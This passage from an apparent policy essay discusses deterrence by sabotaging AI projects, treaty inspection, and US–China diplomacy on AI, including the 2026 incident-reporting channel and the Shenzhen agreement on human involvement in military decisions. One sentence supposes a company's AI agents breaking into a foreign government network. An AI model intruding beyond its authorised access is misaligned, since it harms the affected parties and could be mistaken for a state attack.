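Critics doubt that the threat would be reliable. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI research has no obvious point at which a rival must strike. If the last stage took only weeks, spies might notice too late, and if they misread ordinary research, their government might start a needless war. Sabotage would also only delay a target that has copies of its weights. Gan, citing Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), says new technology can make deterrence temporary, for example by letting a country hide or defend its project.

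Both Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty keep force as a last resort, but a treaty also provides inspectors, so a government that suspects cheating can check before it attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that great powers would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, but that is not a reason to rely on it.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have a short diplomatic record on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this with official talks about other military uses of AI. Relations then got worse. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 told agencies to counter Chinese influence in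 international bodies, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the two countries as further apart on AI policy than at any time in the past decade.

The incidents of summer 2026 helped bring the United States and China back to the subject. By mid-September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters reported that the two sides planned their next exchange by November.

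The incident channel is useful, though it does not slow AI development in either country. Even Australia, a friendly country, waited almost three months for OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese government network, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American state, and a direct line could prevent a dangerous mistake.

Trump and Xi met again in November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This goes further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. Without a text, it is unclear what counts as taking part. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation might qualify without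 exercising much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments set clear limits.

Neither of these agreements restricts the training of more powerful models, and both governments have taken positions that would make a treaty difficult. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle superintelligence, although he added that "we have to watch it". At home he has accepted only a voluntary accord. His stance seems to rule out the kind of international body that both Plan A and MIRI's draft require, one with power over American data centres.

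China is more willing to talk about international rules, but Sandia's researchers found that the two governments disagree about how large a role the United Nations should play in setting them. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply chain. Beijing counts American chip controls as examples of this, while Amodei wants to keep them in place throughout any negotiations.
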